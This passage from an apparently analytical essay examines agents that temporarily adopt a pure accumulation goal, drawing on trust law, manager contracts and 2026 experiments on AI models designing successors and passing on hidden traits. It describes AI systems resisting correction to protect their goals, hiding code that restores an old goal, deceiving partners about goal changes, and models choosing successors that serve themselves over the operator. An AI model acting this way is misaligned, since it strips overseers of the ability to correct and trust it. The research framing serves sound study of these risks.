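The right-hand side is at least 1, so the trustees gain only if a permanent conversion would more than double their final holdings. The 20 percent gain from cheaper loans is far too small. Even if a permanent conversion would quadruple the fund, their best option would be a one-in-three chance of never returning, for an expected gain of 33 percent.

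Like the impostor among hard bargainers, the trustees could do better by deceiving their partners. Parfit says the same is true of promises unless other people can reliably detect lies. Miller and colleagues expect partners to look for hard-to-fake evidence, such as code that states a system's goal in a form others can easily check.

### Getting the old goal back

The converted fund would be reluctant to restore its original goal of building hospitals, for the same reason the trustees were reluctant to drop it. Under the new goal, building hospitals in 2100 would waste about $3.9 billion, so the fund would spend most of that on lawyers if necessary to prevent it. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that sensibly protects its goal will also resist designers who try to correct it.

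An AI system might therefore hide a program in itself that later restores the old goal. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a former paperclip maximizer suspects that its earlier self did this and then erased the memory, so it uses a lot of computing power to search for the program. Miller and colleagues expect such searches to be common, which would reduce the gain from converting.

The trustees could instead give a court the original charter and the power to replace the board in 2100. This doesn't need the fund's consent, but the court has to remain honest and stronger than the fund for 75 years. The fund would have a strong incentive to influence the judges or move its money abroad, and both would get easier as it grew.

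A time limit avoids depending on a court. Parfit's drug wears off by itself, and the man who takes it is unlikely to arrange a permanent supply while a robber is in his house. But a competent board with 75 years to prepare might find a way to extend a limit it disliked. The trustees could avoid this by writing the date into the new goal, so that the board wants the largest possible fund on January 1, 2100, and cares about nothing that happens later. It would then have no reason to resist the hospitals. But it would take any deal that added a dollar to the fund in 2099 and left a ruinous bill for 2101, and it couldn't postpone the date if the competition for resources were still going on.

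Several goal changes in a row can harm an agent's original goal more than a single change would. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a third agent, which loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because under their shared goal the extra thumbtacks make up for having no paperclips. The former paperclip maximizer accepted both changes willingly and now wants to destroy paperclips. It could have prevented this by committing in advance to refuse any later change that was bad for paperclips. But an ally might then trust it less, because it would still be guarding its old goal.

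The trustees could also keep their own goal and give only the day-to-day management to someone who loves growth. Nobody would have to be converted back, because the trustees could dismiss the manager in 2100. But they would give up some of the gains, since they would still have to guard the plan and resist their own impatience. They would also have to trust the manager, and Omohundro points out that a system will be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's, including its copies'.

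### Hiring someone with a different goal

Similarly, the economist John Vickers showed in 1985 that business owners who want only profit can gain by hiring managers who also care about sales. The owners gain because rivals who see an aggressive manager cut their own production, as in the earlier example of the firm that likes selling.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that when firms compete by choosing how much to make, owners should reward managers for production by more than the profit it brings. When firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, owners should reward production by less than that profit.

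Suppose two firms have no production costs. Each sells 120 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's price. An owner can discourage sales by deducting a fixed amount per sale when calculating the manager's bonus. Each manager can see the other's contract.

| Deduction per sale | First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
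|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $40 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| $7.50 at the first firm only | $44 | $41 | $3,212 | $3,362 |
| $5.45 at both firms | $43.64 | $43.64 | $3,332 | $3,332 |

A manager who is less eager for sales sets a higher price, the rival raises its price in response, and both owners benefit. With a deduction of about $5.45 at both firms, neither owner can gain by changing theirs. So the most useful manager may be more or less eager for sales than the owner, depending on the market, and neither case gives owners a general reason to hire people who love wealth.

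The evidence from real firms is mixed. Bloomfield found that firms that credibly disclose executives' pay tie it to revenue more often when a commitment to aggressive competition would help them more. Rivals also seem to adjust their production in response to disclosed contracts. But the tests in Chopin's *Executive compensation in oligopolies* failed to confirm the theory's predictions, although most firms did reward managers for higher profits.

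Delegation is safer than conversion because the owners still want what they wanted before and can change the contract. But it can create a new accumulator if the manager keeps part of the earnings. Suppose a manager earns 6 percent a year for the hospital fund, keeps 1 percentage point as a fee, and reinvests the whole fee at 6 percent. The fund grows at 5 percent, as it would have without the manager, and by 2100 the fund has $3.9 billion and the manager has $4.0 billion.

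### Peter Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, tried to make his fortune accumulate for generations. He left about £100,000 to his wife and children and put the rest, at least £600,000, into a trust. The trustees were to reinvest all the income until every male descendant alive at his death had died. The fortune would then go to the senior male heirs of his three sons.

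The family challenged the will, but the courts upheld it, and the House of Lords made the final decision in 1805. Critics had calculated that the trust might grow to tens of millions of pounds. Parliament responded in 1800 with the Accumulations Act, which generally limited how long such trusts could accumulate income, for example to 21 years after the founder's death. The act didn't apply to Thellusson's trust.

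The last grandson died in 1856, and the heirs divided the estate in 1859 after another lawsuit. At 4 percent a year, the original £600,000 would have grown to about £6 million by 1856, but by the usual account, mismanagement and legal fees had left little more than the original sum.

Thellusson's accumulation ended when he had said it should, because the time limit depended on his grandsons' lives, which the trustees couldn't prolong. But the fund didn't grow as intended. The instruction to accumulate didn't make the trustees good at it, and it gave relatives, lawyers and legislators reasons to interfere. England removed most of its limits on accumulation in 2009 but kept a 21-year limit for charities, so a hospital charity there could not normally reinvest all its income until 2100.

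### AI systems that help train their successors

Companies can already use an older AI system to write training data for a new one and to test the results. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic warned that AI systems could become able to design, build and train more capable successors by themselves, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

Hao and Ho (2026) tested what kind of successor a model would choose in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They trained versions of five openly available models on statements about what "I" refers to. For example, they taught one version that it was its goal, and that any system with the same goal was also itself. The statements included no preferences about what should happen to the model or its successor. An operator then asked each version to develop a more capable successor, and the version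 chose how to set it up.

| What the model takes itself to be | Successor continues the model | Successor puts the model's instructions first | Successor follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights (the numbers set in training) | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| The process now running | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its family of models | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
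| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

In another test, the version that identified with its goal gave its successor the same goal 98 percent of the time, which fits the presumption that agents try to preserve their goals. But no option offered the model more resources for its goal in exchange for a successor with a different goal, so we can't tell whether any version would have built an accumulator as a means to its own goal. The models also only picked from a list, and Hao and Ho caution that they might act differently if they were really building a successor.

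A successor can also inherit traits that nobody chose. In "subliminal learning", a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output doesn't mention it. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes a teacher that passed on a preference for owls. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), teachers that loved a particular animal paraphrased ordinary text, and students trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal. This happened even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

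This kind of inheritance is fragile. It occurred only when teacher and student shared the same underlying model, according to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on a training method that adjusts only a small add-on to the model. In one case, a student's chance of mentioning wolves when asked about animals rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent, but only to 12.9 percent when the researchers left out the standard instructions that had accompanied the training data. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model.

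Traits can also change over several generations. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as flattery or contempt for humanity and trained each generation on its predecessor's output. The traits mostly persisted or faded, and in one set of 270 runs they grew substantially in only 12. They grew reliably when each generation started from the previous model and learned to prefer its answers to the original model's. This growth mostly stopped when each generation started from the original model instead.

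None of these experiments tested a desire for resources or a plan to give one up later. But they suggest a risk for an AI system that temporarily becomes a pure accumulator and trains a successor on its output in the meantime. That output would contain many examples of gathering resources but might never mention the plan to switch back, so the successor could learn to accumulate without learning when to stop. The successor might still pick up the plan. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments in which a student picked up a teacher's intentions even after researchers removed every case of the teacher acting on them. But such transfer can be fragile, so telling the successor about the plan directly would be much safer.

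### How failed returns add up

Pure accumulators could spread even if no founder wanted them to, because some lineages that convert to pure accumulation temporarily may never switch back. Suppose all lineages start with equal resources and a postponed goal. Half never convert. The other half convert every century, which makes them 6 percent richer by the end of it. Each conversion carries a 5 percent chance of never switching back, a gamble that a risk-neutral founder should accept by the condition above. Lineages that fail to switch back keep the 6 percent advantage in every later century.

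| Centuries | Share held by lineages that never convert | Share held by converts that have always returned | Share held by pure accumulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 3% |
| 10 | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| 25 | 19% | 22% | 59% |
| 50 | 5% | 7% | 88% |

After 50 centuries, the founders who chose to convert had, on average, about 42 percent more resources serving their original goals than if they had refused. But all of those resources belonged to the 8 percent of their lineages that returned every time. Like a gambler who stakes everything on favorable bets, a founder who keeps taking this risk will almost certainly lose the goal.

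These figures leave out spending. Suppose every lineage converts to pure accumulation once, 5 percent never convert back, and the rest then start spending 1 percent of their wealth a year. By the share equation, the pure accumulators own half of all wealth after about 293 years and 99 percent after about 750.

Miller and colleagues expect fierce competition to push agents in a similar direction. If a slight disadvantage is fatal and everyone has the same technology, an agent that refuses a profitable change of goal will die out. The survivors would end up with nearly the same goal, but it might not be a love of wealth. Miller and colleagues expect it to be whatever goal best influences other agents, which could include a strong wish to keep promises. They also think a former paperclip maximizer would probably always care somewhat about paperclips, because it would have accepted only changes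 it expected to produce more of them.

The lineages could agree not to convert, or to limit how much weight they give to a new goal. Miller and colleagues note that such an agreement is easier to enforce because a change of goal helps an agent influence others only if they can see the change. An agent might still cheat by showing the change to a single neighbor. It could also convert secretly from everyone so that it needs less planning and fewer safeguards, but then no one would offer it better terms.
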